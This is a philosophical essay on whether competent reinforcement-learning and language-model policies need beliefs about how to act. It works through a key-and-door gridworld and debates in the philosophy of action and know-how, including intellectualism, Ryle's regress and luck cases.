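# Do competent AI policies need beliefs about how to act?

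## What it would be for a policy to hold a belief about how to act

In machine learning, a policy is the mapping from what an agent observes to its next action. An agent here is any system that acts on its surroundings and observes the result, such as a chess program, a warehouse robot or a language model that operates a web browser. Many policies come from reinforcement learning, a family of training methods in which a system tries actions, receives a numerical reward when things go well, and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that led to the reward.

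When people act on purpose, they can usually say how they expected the action to work, and philosophers have long tied intentional action to such beliefs. Nobody has settled whether a trained system that reliably reaches its goals must have something similar, partly because the question is hard to test experimentally and partly because "has a belief about how to act" can mean several things. A result about one of these meanings may not apply to another.

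### A grid with a key and a door

A very small world is enough to pull the meanings apart.

```
K  .  #  .  .
.  A  D  .  G
.  .  #  .  .
```

The agent starts at A, in a room on the left. A wall (#) separates it from the goal square, G, and the only gap in the wall is a locked door, D. The key, K, lies in the top left corner. At each step the agent moves one square up, down, left or right. It picks up the key by stepping on it and needs the key to pass through the door. The shortest route takes seven moves. The agent goes left and up to the key, right and down back to A, and then right three times to G. The first two moves take it away from the goal.

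The agent's situation is its position together with whether it carries the key. Eighteen situations can arise. In one, the agent is already at the goal, so it has to move in the other seventeen. Suppose three different machines could control the agent. The first is a table with seventeen rows, each pairing a situation with a move. The second is a planner that stores a model of the grid, works forward through possible sequences of moves until one ends on the goal, and makes the first move of that sequence. The third is a neural network that takes in a picture of the grid as numbers, transforms them through layers of weighted sums, and outputs a move. Its weights were set by reinforcement learning. In each of the seventeen situations, all three machines make the same move.

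Strictly speaking, they are one policy built in three ways. *Agents and Devices* (2018), which proposes a test of whether behaviour is agent-like, writes a policy as $\pi(y_k \mid y_{<k}, x_{<k})$, the probability of the next action $y_k$ given all earlier actions $y$ and observations $x$. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of a whole sequence of actions. The formula doesn't specify the mechanism that produces the probabilities. Researchers also use "policy" for that mechanism, and the question about beliefs only makes sense in this wider use.

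A goal-conditioned policy takes the goal as a further input, so the same system can go to G today and to the bottom right corner tomorrow. Policies also differ in whether they are model-based or model-free. Engineers give a model-based agent a component that predicts the results of actions, which the agent uses to plan. A model-free agent has no such component. The planner is model-based, while the network is model-free, as is the table if trial and error filled in its rows. Ashton and Franklin (2025), in *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality*, liken model-free agents to fast, habitual human thinking and model-based agents to slow deliberation. These labels describe what the engineers built in, so a model-free network may still have learnt, in training, to do something that amounts to prediction.

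### How things are, what follows, and what is a way to what

A means-end belief is a belief that a certain action, or course of action, is a way to reach a certain goal. The question here is whether each machine believes that fetching the key is a way to reach the goal. It is easy to confuse this with whether the machine has a state belief or a world model. A state belief is a belief-like state about how things are now, such as that the key is in the corner and the door is locked. A world model is information that predicts what follows from each action in each situation. For example, it predicts that stepping into the door with the key puts the agent in the doorway, and that stepping into it without the key leaves the agent where it was.

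The philosopher David Chalmers (2025) gives a short example of the last kind in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, where he imagines a log of an AI system's attitudes during a game of chess. The log contains the goal of winning, then a judgement, held with 80 per cent confidence, that moving the queen to f8 will win, then the new goal of making that move, then the move. The judgement links the first goal to the second. In the grid, the corresponding entry would link reaching G to fetching the key.

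State beliefs can exist without the other two. Cummins (1986), in *Inexplicit Information*, discusses Daniel Dennett's story of a designer who complained about a rival chess program that "It thinks it should get its queen out early." Suppose the program contains an instruction to move the queen out early. The running system represents the positions of the pieces and that the game is in its early stages, but it carries out the instruction without representing it, roughly as a rubber band stretches when pulled without representing a rule to stretch. It can't use the claim that the queen should come out early as a premise in reasoning, or revise it in response to evidence. Cummins concludes that the programmer believed in bringing the queen out early and the system did not. A network for the grid could likewise represent the key, door and agent accurately, then use a fixed procedure to turn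 that representation into a move.

Having a world model doesn't guarantee a means-end belief either. For seventeen situations and four moves, the planner needs 68 predictions, and none of them is that the key is a way to G. That follows from the 68 together, as a forced win follows from the rules of chess, but something has to work it out. The planner does this by searching, which gives it a list of seven moves that leads to G. The list is a plan representation, an internal state that stands for later actions and helps to bring them about. But what the planner has found, that left, up, right, down, right, right, right leads to G, is more detailed than the belief that the key is a way to G. The planner may never single out "fetch the key" as a step.

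Butlin's *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* argues that reinforcement learning is sensitive to the instrumental value of outputs, and so yields systems that exploit the effects of their outputs on what they observe next. If trial and error filled the table, the row for the starting square contains "left" because going left eventually led to the goal. That fact explains why the row is there, but the row doesn't contain it, so it would be a mistake to credit the table with believing it. Cummins gives a similar example of an expert and a novice with a broken appliance. The expert follows the rule that if the appliance doesn't start, check the plug. The novice believes that an unplugged appliance won't start, and must reason from that to checking the plug. The novice is slower and makes different errors, but the novice's belief, unlike the expert's rule, would also help someone who wanted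 to stop the appliance from starting.

### When an inner state counts as a belief

Philosophers disagree about what it takes to have a belief at all, and none of this settles the question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) reports that most contemporary philosophers of mind accept the bulk of the representational picture, but the alternatives have able defenders and imply different answers about the grid.

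Functional accounts identify a belief by what it does. On the simplest version, to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if it were true. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) trace this version to Robert Stalnaker and Ruth Barcan Marcus. They point out in *AI Wellbeing* that it could count a simple reinforcement-learning agent as having beliefs, provided the agent responded to changes around it in ways that promoted its goals. So within the grid as drawn, either all three machines have beliefs or none does.

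However, a policy's dispositions also include what it would do if the grid were different. Suppose the key were moved to the bottom left corner. The table would still take the agent left and up to the corner where the key used to be. The agent would stop there, because the table has no row for being in that corner without a key. The planner would go to the key once its model included the new position. The network's behavior would depend on its training. So the table's disposition was to visit a corner, and it looked like a disposition to fetch a key only because the key was there.

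The agent's behaviour doesn't force even this reading, because behaviour never reveals one belief in isolation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes the standard form of this objection to Roderick Chisholm: someone who believes it will rain takes an umbrella only if they also believe umbrellas keep rain off and would rather stay dry. Similarly, an agent that visited the corner might want the goal and believe the key would help it get there, or it might simply want the key. Richer functional accounts therefore require separate states that interact. The Encyclopedia lists a causal role that in effect defines means-end belief: believing that an action would lead to an outcome, together with wanting that outcome and having no stronger conflicting desire, typically causes an intention to act. The table fails this stricter test because it has no separate part that could serve as the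 desire. The planner passes more easily, since its target square and its predictions are distinct components.

On the interpretationist account, a system believes whatever an observer must attribute to it to predict its behaviour well. Dennett, the account's best-known advocate, requires that the attribution predict better than treating the system as a physical object or as an artefact with a known design. Seventeen rows are easy to read, so anyone who has the table gains little by crediting it with beliefs. The planner is harder to judge, because its design is also easy to follow. A network with millions of weights can't be read that way, and "it is going for the key so that it can get through the door" may be the best prediction available. It is slightly odd that whether a system has beliefs should depend on how hard it is to predict by other means. The test in *Agents and Devices* is similar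 in spirit. It computes, from behaviour alone, the probability that an agent is pursuing some reward function, so three machines that make identical moves get identical scores.

On the representational account, a belief is an internal state that carries the content and helps produce behaviour. The planner's finished search is a good candidate for a means-end belief, and the table has none. We can't tell whether the network has one without examining it. Software sometimes makes this examination trivial. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss language-model agents in a simulated town that store their observations, goals and daily plans as English sentences in a file, and act on them. A network is harder to examine because its activations aren't labelled with what they represent.

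Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, gives four conditions that together suffice for an internal state to represent a feature: the state carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, exploiting it enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a part in the mechanism behind that behaviour. Yetman leaves open whether such representations amount to beliefs. Information here is mutual information, $I(X,Y) = H(X) - H(X \mid Y)$, the amount by which learning Y reduces uncertainty about X. On the seven-move route the agent chooses twice without the key and five times with it, so the uncertainty about whether it has the key is about 0.86 bits, and an internal state that always tracks the key removes all of it. But "fetching the key is a way to reach the goal" is true at every step, so there is no uncertainty about it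 to reduce, and no state in any of the machines can carry information about it in this sense. To apply the condition, a researcher has to vary the grid so that the key sometimes isn't a way to the goal, for instance by opening a second gap in the wall.

Some philosophers would require still more. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, note that tracks in the snow carry information about wildlife although the snow knows nothing about wildlife. They argue that a belief, unlike other representations, is defective if it is false. If a language model is trained only to predict text, the standard for its internal states is how well they help with prediction, even when they form an accurate world model. Further training that rewards truthfulness can change that standard. By the same reasoning, the grid network, which was trained to get reward, might have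 no beliefs, whatever its activations contain.

That objection to the word "belief" is serious, but it matters less for prediction, because a state that carries the content and guides the policy's moves is just as informative under another name. For the question about policies, it is enough that the state is belief-like. Chalmers suggests speaking of generalised attitudes, a class wide enough to include a thermostat's target temperature, and *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) represents an AI's beliefs as a causal model without making any claim about minds.

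### What "competent" covers

The case of the moved key shows that success can be narrow. A policy may be competent at one fixed task, and a table of seventeen rows is enough for the grid as drawn. It may be competent at many goals, able to reach any of the thirteen squares on which the agent can stand, and thirteen tables, one for each square, would be enough for that. Or it may be competent in changed surroundings, where the key, the door or the walls are somewhere new. Competence at many goals doesn't imply competence in changed surroundings, since the thirteen tables are useless once the key moves.

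*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) measures something close to the last kind. Its test grids come in five sizes, from 7 to 15 squares a side, and six wall densities, from open floor to mazes with no circular paths. Each combination has ten random grids with ten attempts at each, for a total of 3,000 attempts. The paper compares the agent with A*, a search algorithm that finds a shortest path. Each attempt ends after one and a half times the length of that path, to filter out agents that shuttle back and forth. In the key-and-door grid, the same limit would allow ten moves.

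In principle, this kind of success doesn't settle the matter. If the key can be anywhere in the left room, the goal anywhere in the right room, and the door in any of the three rows, there are 108 layouts, and a table that covers all of them has 1,836 rows. The table matches the planner move for move on those layouts, but it contains no more of a plan than before. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block argued more generally that two systems could be alike in all their actual and possible behaviour and still differ in how they process information, and that this difference could decide whether the behaviour is intelligent. His example was a machine that converses sensibly by looking up stored replies. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, locates the machine's failing in its linguistic behaviour, not in its inner processes.

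If each of a hundred squares may or may not be wall, there are about 10<sup>30</sup> possible layouts, far too many for a table to store in practice. A system that does well on a random sample of them must be compressing the problem somehow. It is much harder to say whether it has to compress the problem into anything like a plan.

### What an overseer could read

The answer matters to people who supervise AI systems, because if competence guaranteed a plan state that someone could find, an overseer could read the plan and stop the system before it acted. Chalmers adds that finding which concepts are active wouldn't be enough. The overseer would also need to know whether a system that represents a war is predicting one or aiming at one.

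The guarantee would have to be both that the belief exists and that researchers can find it. They can look with tools such as probes, which are small classifiers trained to read a chosen property from a network's activations. But Cummins describes how a system can have information without any token that represents it. A fault-finding program checks the capacitors only after it has verified the power supply. When it reaches the capacitors, it has the information that the power is fine purely because of where it is in its routine, and no entry in its memory records this. A network might likewise have the information that "the key comes first" in the order in which one computation leads to the next.

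A policy may have a plan state that doesn't control its behaviour. In *Representation and Agency*, Shea points out that when observers attribute goals and means from behaviour, those goals and means must be somewhat coherent, because only a coherent pattern supports the attribution. Real internal representations may not be coherent. One part of a network could represent the way to the key while another part sends the agent elsewhere. If a policy can be competent without a plan state, an overseer who searches a capable system and finds none has learnt very little about what it will do next.

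## The argument that acting intentionally requires a belief about means

Someone who stops a car on purpose presses a pedal and believes that the pedal stops the car. Several philosophers have generalised from cases like this to the principle that nobody does anything intentionally without a belief about how to do it. If the principle holds for machines, and a trained policy acts intentionally, then the policy has a means-end belief, and we can infer this without looking inside the network.

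The argument comes from a dispute about know-how, such as knowing how to swim. Gilbert Ryle argued in 1949 that know-how is a different kind of thing from knowledge of facts, and philosophers who agree with him are called anti-intellectualists. Intellectualists hold that knowing how to swim is knowing a fact, namely that a certain way of moving is a way to swim. They have often argued from the grammar of "knows how", but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* also sets out a case for intellectualism that starts from intentional action instead.

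### From plans to beliefs

Both camps mostly accept the first premise, that anyone who does something intentionally knows how to do it. Ryle compared a clown with a clumsy man. Both men trip and tumble, but only the clown does it on purpose, and only his tumbling displays know-how.

The next premise introduces belief. Alvin Goldman (1970) held that an intentional action must have an action plan among its causes, and that the plan includes beliefs that specify the means. In *Know-How, Action, and Luck*, Pavese describes such a plan as a list of basic acts, which are things the person can do directly, together with the belief that doing them would or might bring about the result. Alfred Mele and Paul Moser (1994) and many other theorists of action agree that acting intentionally requires a plan. The requirement is partly meant to exclude flukes. If a gunman sets out to kill a man, and the man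 dies in a way unrelated to the gunman's plan, the gunman was too lucky to have killed him intentionally.

The principle that comes out of this, for any agent S and any action φ, is:

> If S φs intentionally, there are means $m_1, \ldots, m_n$ that S truly believes to be means for S to φ.

In the grid with the key and the door, an agent that reached the goal intentionally would have to believe that some particular means would get it there. Believing this about the planner's list of seven moves would meet the requirement.

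The belief has to be true because the principle is about success, and a belief alone explains only why somebody tries. If Alice stops her car by pressing the pedal, her belief about the pedal explains the stop only because it was true. If it had been false, she would have tried just as hard and most likely failed.

It is harder to say how confident the agent must be that its method will work. Pavese settles on the belief that the method is sufficiently likely to work, where the threshold varies with the task. Requiring the belief that it will work would be too strict, since people do things on purpose while doubting that they will succeed. Requiring the belief that it usually works would also be too strict, since a batter who misses 19 times out of 20 may still hit the ball intentionally the other time. The plan can be general. A babysitter may know how to deal with all sorts of children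 without having a plan for each tantrum, and Pavese replies that the babysitter has general beliefs about how to find out what will calm a child. By the same reasoning, an agent that copes with many layouts of the grid wouldn't need a stored plan for each, because "get the key, wherever it is" would be enough.

The required belief is about the means, so an agent can act intentionally without firmly believing that it is succeeding. Pavese, in *Factive Mindreading in the Folk Psychology of Action*, uses Donald Davidson's example of a man making ten carbon copies at once, who isn't sure that all ten are coming through. If they do come through, he seems to have made them intentionally. Pavese applies the point to an experiment by Vekony and colleagues (2021), in which participants read about Andy, who makes 92 per cent of his free throws in basketball. Lightning cuts the power just as the ball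 leaves his hands, so he neither sees nor hears it go in. Participants overwhelmingly said that he sank the shot intentionally, but they were much less willing to say that he knew he was sinking it. This counts against the view that acting intentionally requires knowing that one is succeeding. It doesn't count against the principle about means, because the experimenters didn't ask whether Andy knew what means he was taking.

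Williamson, who defended intellectualism with Jason Stanley in 2001, treats the belief as a premise in practical reasoning. When an agent wants some outcome P, the premise "If I do A, I'll bring it about that P" links wanting P to doing A. He finds some low-level means-end reasoning even in a person who smashes crockery on a whim, and his account of desire covers sheep and giant pandas. But he accepts that the reasoning, once put into words, is typically an idealised reconstruction of a messy process that nobody articulated. Such a reconstruction can correctly describe what a process achieves without matching each of its parts. So even if Williamson is right about pandas, it doesn't follow that a panda's brain, or a network, contains a separate item with the content of the premise.

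### Lotteries, bombs and the step to know-how

John Gibbons (2001) argued that intentional action requires knowledge of the means, not just a true belief about them. In one of his cases, someone who picks the right wire by luck doesn't defuse a bomb intentionally. If they had talked themselves into thinking it was the red wire, and it was, they would have a true belief about the means, but their success would still look like luck.

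His other case is a fair lottery, which nobody can win intentionally. Alone, this is weak support for requiring knowledge, because a sensible buyer never believed the ticket was likely to win, so the belief requirement already explains the verdict. Losing a fair lottery provides stronger support. Pavese, Henne and Beddor (2023) point out in *Epistemic Luck, Knowledge-How, and Intentional Action* that it doesn't seem intentional even when the person wants to lose. Such a person has a true and well-supported belief that buying a ticket will very likely lead to a loss, but plausibly doesn't know that it will.

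The same paper tests whether people who aren't philosophers share these judgements. In one of its stories, Alvin wants to congratulate whoever won a promotion. He wrongly thinks that Ed won it and that a certain email address is Ed's. Susan won it and the address is hers, so by luck his message reaches the right person. In the control version, Alvin is right on both counts. Each of the 478 participants read one version of one of three such stories and rated their agreement with statements about it from −50 to 50. Average agreement that the agent acted intentionally was 43 in the control versions and −10 in the lucky ones. Average agreement that the agent knew how to do it was 40 in the control versions and 4 in the lucky ones.

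Pavese and colleagues take this large drop as support for the knowledge requirement. In their statistical analysis, however, the path through participants' judgements about knowledge accounted for only roughly 11 points of the drop in intentionality, while about 40 points remained as a direct effect of the story. Something about the lucky stories other than the missing knowledge may explain much of the drop. Philosophers also disagree about individual cases. Yuri Cath describes Charlie, who learns to change a light bulb from the one accurate page of a manual that its disgruntled author had otherwise filled with misleading instructions. Cath judges that Charlie knows how to change a bulb, although he was too lucky for his belief to count as knowledge.

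If Gibbons is right, everyone who acts intentionally knows how to do what they are doing and knows that some particular means is a way to do it. Intellectualists say that the two go together because know-how consists at least partly in this knowledge of means. This is an inference to the best explanation, so a rival explanation would weaken it. Kieran Setiya (2012) offers one, on which know-how is the ability to do the thing intentionally. Pavese objects that this ability itself needs explaining. If intentional action rested on both a belief about means and a separate state of know-how, we would have to explain how the two work together. And to explain how a footballer scores on purpose, it seems enough to say that she knows how to score, without also listing her beliefs.

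Most of this last step is optional for trained policies. Someone who thinks that a policy acts intentionally can infer that it has a belief about means without settling what know-how is. The dispute over luck is also less pressing for policies than for people. If thousands of training episodes had given a policy a correct means-end state, its correctness would hardly be an accident.

### Reliable success for the wrong reason

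The argument can't drop the word "intentional" and rely on reliable success alone, as a case from Katherine Hawley (2003) shows. Susie wants to annoy Joe and thinks that her smoking does it. Joe doesn't mind smoke, but whenever Susie smokes she taps on her cigarette packet without noticing, and the tapping annoys him. She succeeds whenever she tries, yet it seems wrong to say that she knows how to annoy Joe, or that she annoys him intentionally.

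Bengson and colleagues (2007) found that non-philosophers react in much the same way to a similar story. Irina, a novice skater, has the wrong idea of how to do a jump called the Salchow, but she also has a neurological condition that happens to turn each of her mistaken attempts into a perfect one. Both women have a false belief about means, so these cases separate success from having a true belief. They leave open whether an agent could succeed with no means-end belief at all.

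A machine could easily be in that position. Suppose engineers build one to annoy Joe, and it can either smoke or wait. It receives a reward of 1 whenever its microphone picks up a groan from Joe, and it loses 0.1 for each cigarette. A loose part taps on the packet every time the machine smokes. The machine keeps a running average of the reward from each option, and the averages settle at 0.9 for smoking and 0 for waiting. They would have been the same if Joe had hated smoke and never noticed the tapping, so they contain no information about which part of the smoking routine annoys him. Susie has a false theory about what annoys Joe, but the machine has no theory about it at all.

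If the machine is given a third option, tapping without smoking, it will score that option at 1 after some trial and error and stop smoking. Susie might go on smoking for years. The machine ends up doing what works because it works, which Susie never does, but the history of the tapping explains this without crediting the machine with knowing how to annoy Joe. Butlin discusses a leak in a gas hose that persists because the gas poisons anyone who tries to mend it. The leak lasts because of its effects, but poisoning people isn't its function. Learning from feedback does produce functions, on an account Butlin takes from earlier work by Nicholas Shea, because a feature that learning has kept for some effect has the function of producing that effect. The function of the machine's tapping would then be to annoy Joe. But a thing can have a function without having any beliefs about it, as a heart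 does when it pumps blood.

The same kind of mistake could occur in the grid if the key opened nothing and a switch under the corner square released the door. A network trained there might represent the key as what opens the door, which would put it in Susie's position, or it might just go to the corner. Either way, it would get through the door every time.

### A fist that might not clench

Setiya's main objection concerns basic actions. A man who was paralysed by an injury has healed but doesn't believe it. He forms the intention to clench his fist, and the fist clenches. He seems to have clenched it intentionally, although he had no belief that he could.

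According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Pavese replies that the man may still have had a high enough degree of confidence, and that a degree of confidence can itself amount to knowledge. The second claim sounds odd, since a person who is 40 per cent confident of something doesn't ordinarily know it. In *Probabilistic Knowledge in Action*, Pavese (2019) takes the idea from Sarah Moss, who argues that probabilistic beliefs can themselves be knowledge.

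The reply works well enough if the patient thinks his hand has a fair chance of clenching. If he thinks there is practically no chance, he doesn't believe that success is "sufficiently likely" on any natural reading of the phrase, and a defender of the reply has to deny that he clenched his fist intentionally. Pavese says something similar about a case in which a gunman forces Bill to shoot baskets and Bill sinks every shot while convinced that he will miss. On Pavese's account, Bill intentionally throws the ball and aims it, but doesn't intentionally sink it. The patient, however, performs no smaller act that could count as intentional in this way, except perhaps trying to clench his fist.

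*Acting as a Reason* gives a case that isn't basic, in which someone intends to repair a television by beating on it while quite confident that the beating makes things worse. The example shows that a person can have an intention without believing that the means will work. It doesn't refute the principle, which covers only intentional success, and most people would call it luck if the television started working. Still, the example shows how much the principle depends on the word "intentionally", since a good deal of purposeful activity can go on without the belief.

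Setiya leaves room for a similar requirement on complex actions. He thinks that a person who acts intentionally must know how to do either the thing itself or something else that is a means to it. His objection may still apply to policies, even though an agent reaches the goal square by doing other things, because which actions are basic for an agent (not done by doing something else) depends on its makeup. A pianist, for example, can play a scale as one movement. Similarly, some reinforcement learning systems use "options", which are bundles of small actions selected as a unit. If training has combined the seven moves into one routine, then going to G may be as basic for the network as clenching a fist is for a person, and anyone making the argument would still have to show that a belief about means is required.

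### What kind of agent a policy is

The principle applies to a policy only if the policy acts intentionally, and recent work on artificial agency gives several different answers about what policies do. Butlin's *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* offers a definition of minimal agency with two parts. An agent produces some of its outputs selectively, in response to its inputs, as a result of a process that includes learning. And that process has the sensitivity to instrumental value that Butlin finds in reinforcement learning, with the function of raising some form of feedback over whole episodes. (The machine that annoys Joe fails this test, because nothing it does changes the situation it faces next.)

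Reinforcement learners generally pass Butlin's test for minimal agency, even some very simple ones. One of Butlin's examples is Monte Carlo control, in which the system runs through many episodes, averages the reward that followed each action in each situation, and shifts towards the actions with the higher averages. It never has to represent which situation an action leads to. The table for the grid could have been learnt in this way, and a system running it would then be an agent by Butlin's definition, although it has no claim to a means-end belief. The planner has the best claim to such a belief, but it would not be an agent if a programmer supplied its map, because it would have learnt nothing.

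Butlin also considers a system that learns to copy a reinforcement learner's moves from labelled examples. The copy makes the same moves, but Butlin denies that it is an agent, only because of how it was trained: its training wasn't sensitive to what the moves achieve. In principle the copy and the original could end up with identical weights, and then they couldn't differ in their beliefs about means. Minimal agency therefore can't guarantee a belief about means.

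More demanding kinds of agency come closer to requiring a belief about means. Butlin (2023) argues in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* that model-based systems which search forward can do something that may reasonably be called acting for reasons. One example from the earlier paper is R-Max, an algorithm that learns one table of what follows each action and another of the reward in each situation. It then searches ahead up to a fixed number of steps, much as the planner does. Something like Goldman's action plan therefore exists, at least while the search runs. But people know this because they know how the algorithm works, not because they inferred it from R-Max acting intentionally.

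A 2026 conference paper, *Plans, Planning, and Intention*, argues that planning consists entirely of this kind of simulation, in which an agent uses a model of the environment to simulate the outcomes of future decisions. It argues against Michael Bratman's view that people first settle on an end, which closes deliberation, and then turn to the means. In a simulation, the agent evaluates whole sequences of actions together with their outcomes, so it selects means and ends at once. The paper treats beliefs about transitions, such as the belief that a certain action in one state leads to another state, as representations of means. That is a little hasty, because transitions, like the planner's 68 predictions, amount to a way to the goal only once a search has chained them together. If the thesis is right about people, though, a human plan may also exist only while someone is running it. In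 that case, Goldman's principle wouldn't imply a standing belief that an observer could find at any moment.

Definitions of agency differ on whether an agent must be able to predict the outcomes of its actions. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) makes the essential property of an agent its ability to form counterfactual models of those outcomes. On this definition, every agent has something close to beliefs about what its actions would bring about, and the table isn't an agent. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, prefer a profile with seven dimensions, including representation, expectation and planning, each of which a system can have to a greater or lesser degree. Their example of a low profile is a sponge larva, which can't plan but swims towards light, dodges immediate threats and finds a suitable place on a reef to anchor itself. They see little reason to deny that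 it is an agent, and they treat goal-directed success without planning as an early stage in the evolution of agency.

In *Realist Representational Explanations of Agency Should Require Some Unity of Purpose*, Shea (2025) proposes a requirement that has nothing to do with means, which is that an agent must weigh its conflicting goals in a fairly stable way. A person at a buffet, for example, wants the food but also wants the good opinion of friends. Shea argues that a system which is very good at working out how to achieve a goal at each moment may still defeat itself if its priorities keep shifting, and that this danger grows as its machinery for pursuing goals becomes more sophisticated. Suppose the agent in the grid also had to recharge in the bottom right corner. Even with the right beliefs about how to reach both squares, it could keep turning back halfway to each and never reach either.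 Accurate means-end beliefs are therefore not enough for competence, and an account of intentional action in machines would also have to explain what keeps their priorities stable.

### Whether to call the behaviour intentional

Anyone applying the principle to the trained network has to say whether its trips to the key are intentional. Competence isn't enough to make them intentional, because the table produces the same trips. If they count as intentional because a plan inside the network guides them, the investigator has already found the belief-like state, and the principle adds nothing. If they aren't intentional, the principle doesn't apply to them. Pavese explicitly says that the belief requirement is compatible with agents that are capable only of less than intentional action and are guided by some state that isn't a belief. Pavese adds that people may call that state know-how, but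 that sharing a name doesn't make it the same state as human know-how.

Butterfill (2001) offers independent support for such a category in *Two Kinds of Purposive Action*, which argues that some purposive action happens without any awareness of reasons, while other purposive action happens because the agent is aware of reasons for it, and that the two need different models of explanation. A network that fetches the key could be acting purposively in the first way. Its behaviour would then be neither an accident nor evidence of a belief about keys.

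One way to apply the argument to competent policies would be to link competence to intention. Pavese and Beddor propose that whenever people do something skilfully, they do it intentionally. In support, they point out that theorists have separately required both skilful and intentional action to be under the agent's control. The argument would then apply to competent policies if they were skilled in the relevant sense. But Pavese elsewhere takes skills to be know-how that people acquire through repetition and deliberate practice. Reinforcement learning involves a huge amount of repetition. It is at least as hard to say whether any of that repetition is deliberate as it is to say whether the resulting behaviour is intentional.

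The problem rarely arises with people, because they can explain why they went to the corner and observers already know a lot about how human beings work. Even so, several of the stories that support the principle depend on the storyteller saying what the person believed. Readers judge whether the act was intentional only after learning that Susie thinks it is the smoke, or that Alvin thinks Ed got the job. Nobody could make those judgements just by watching Susie smoke and Joe lose his temper, and observers of a policy often have only its behaviour to go on.

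Agents built on language models are a partial exception, since many of them write out a plan before they act. The plan has the content of a belief about means, but it might not cause the agent's behaviour.

The simplest functional account of belief would make the principle easy to satisfy, but such a belief wouldn't have to correspond to anything in particular in the activations. Researchers who want firmer evidence can look for signs of intention that don't presuppose a belief about means. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* (2026) proposes using interventions to distinguish systems that merely appear to have goals from mechanisms that store and stabilise information about a goal. Such tests could resolve the dispute over whether a policy is acting intentionally, but they require examining the mechanism, which the argument from intentional action was meant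 to make unnecessary.

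## The argument that skill does not rest on beliefs

Gilbert Ryle thought that skill couldn't come from beliefs about how to act, because it takes skill to use a belief. In *Knowing How and Knowing That*, Ryle (1945) attacked what he called the prevailing doctrine, that people act intelligently only when they inwardly consider propositions as they act. (A proposition is something that can be true or false, such as that turning the knob opens the door.) If Ryle was right, a competent policy needs some ability that doesn't consist in having beliefs, and it may not need anything else.

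### Considering a fact before acting on it

Ryle's best-known argument is a regress. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reconstructs it by assuming that know-how is knowledge of facts and then deriving something absurd. Applied to a person tying a knot, the argument goes like this:

1. A person who ties a knot uses their know-how for tying knots.
2. That know-how is knowledge of a fact, namely that crossing the ends in a certain way ties the knot.
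3. To use knowledge of a fact, a person must first contemplate the fact.
4. So the person contemplates the fact about crossing the ends.
5. Contemplating is also something the person does, so it uses know-how for contemplating.
6. That know-how is knowledge of another fact, which the person must contemplate too, and so on without end.

Nobody could finish such a series, yet people tie knots, so at least one of the argument's premises is false. Ryle rejected the premise that know-how is knowledge of facts.

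Stanley and Williamson, following Carl Ginet (1975), replied that people use know-how only in what they do on purpose, as Ryle's own contrast between the clown and the clumsy man suggests. A driver who knows that the light ahead is red brakes, and the thought of the red light may simply come to mind. If it does, contemplating it takes no know-how, and the series stops there. Alva Noë objected that the contemplation might be intentional but unconscious. That is possible, but it is hard to see why it would happen every time someone uses a piece of knowledge.

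Ginet also denied that people have to contemplate a fact to use it. In a passage that Stanley and Williamson quote in *Skill*, he describes leaving a room by automatically turning the knob and pushing the door. He uses his knowledge that this opens the door without putting it into words, even in his head.

The doorknob reply is convincing, and it also explains some evidence that might seem to favour Ryle. Stanley and Krakauer (2013), in *Motor skill depends on knowledge of facts*, mention experiments in which experts performed worse when they monitored their movements step by step. This suggests that experts do better when they don't think about what they know, but they may still know it and use it. Similarly, a means-end belief could guide a trained network's moves without a separate stage in which the network considers the belief.

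### Putting a fact to use

A second version of the regress leaves out contemplation. Suppose that using any fact takes know-how beyond knowing the fact. If know-how is always knowledge of facts, the know-how for using the fact about the knot is knowledge of a further fact. Using that fact takes more know-how, and so on without end. Hertzberg (2023), in *Acting Automatically*, makes the point with assembly instructions, which are useful only to someone who already knows what a screwdriver is and how to use it. If a set of instructions guided every skilled performance, people would need instructions for applying instructions.

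Intellectualists can reply that using a fact is often more like a reflex than an action, so it requires no know-how. Stanley adds that if using a fact were always an action that requires know-how, then using know-how would be one too, and Ryle's own view would also face a regress.

Fridland (2013), in *Problems with Intellectualism*, argues that intellectualists can't adequately explain skilled action if they end the regress with automatic mechanisms. One difficulty is that much of skill seems to consist in using the right fact when it is needed. Brian Weatherson (2017) gives the example of remembering to check the blind spot before reversing a car, which is intelligent even if the driver doesn't do it on purpose. If such remembering draws on know-how, the regress starts again. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, intellectualists might answer that the driver's remembering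 is evidence of know-how, as a tree's rings are evidence of its age, but isn't guided by it. This answer stops the regress, but it means that something other than knowledge of a fact determines which fact the driver uses, and Ryle could have accepted that.

The regress is easiest to see in Carroll's *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895). Achilles wants the Tortoise to draw a conclusion, Z, from two premises, A and B. The Tortoise accepts A and B but not Z, so Achilles adds a premise, C, that if A and B are true then Z must be true. The Tortoise accepts C too, but still not Z. Achilles adds D, that if A, B and C are true then Z must be true, and then E. When the narrator returns some months later, Achilles is still writing in his notebook, and the Tortoise tells him there are several million steps to go.

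Ryle told the same story about a student who understands an argument's premises but can't see that the conclusion follows. Teaching the student more truths won't help. Ryle concluded that knowing a rule of inference means being able to reason in accordance with it. One reply is that the student doesn't really understand the word "if", because understanding it includes a disposition to draw the conclusion. Philosophers dispute that theory of meaning. Even if it is correct, the student lacks a disposition, and learning more truths would not supply it.

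The same thing could happen to the planner in the grid with the key and the door. If an engineer replaced the code that searches through its 68 predictions with a 69th entry, "if a sequence of moves ends on G, make its first move", the agent would stand still. Adding a 70th entry, "apply entry 69", wouldn't help. The planner needs a mechanism built to work through the entries without another entry instructing it to.

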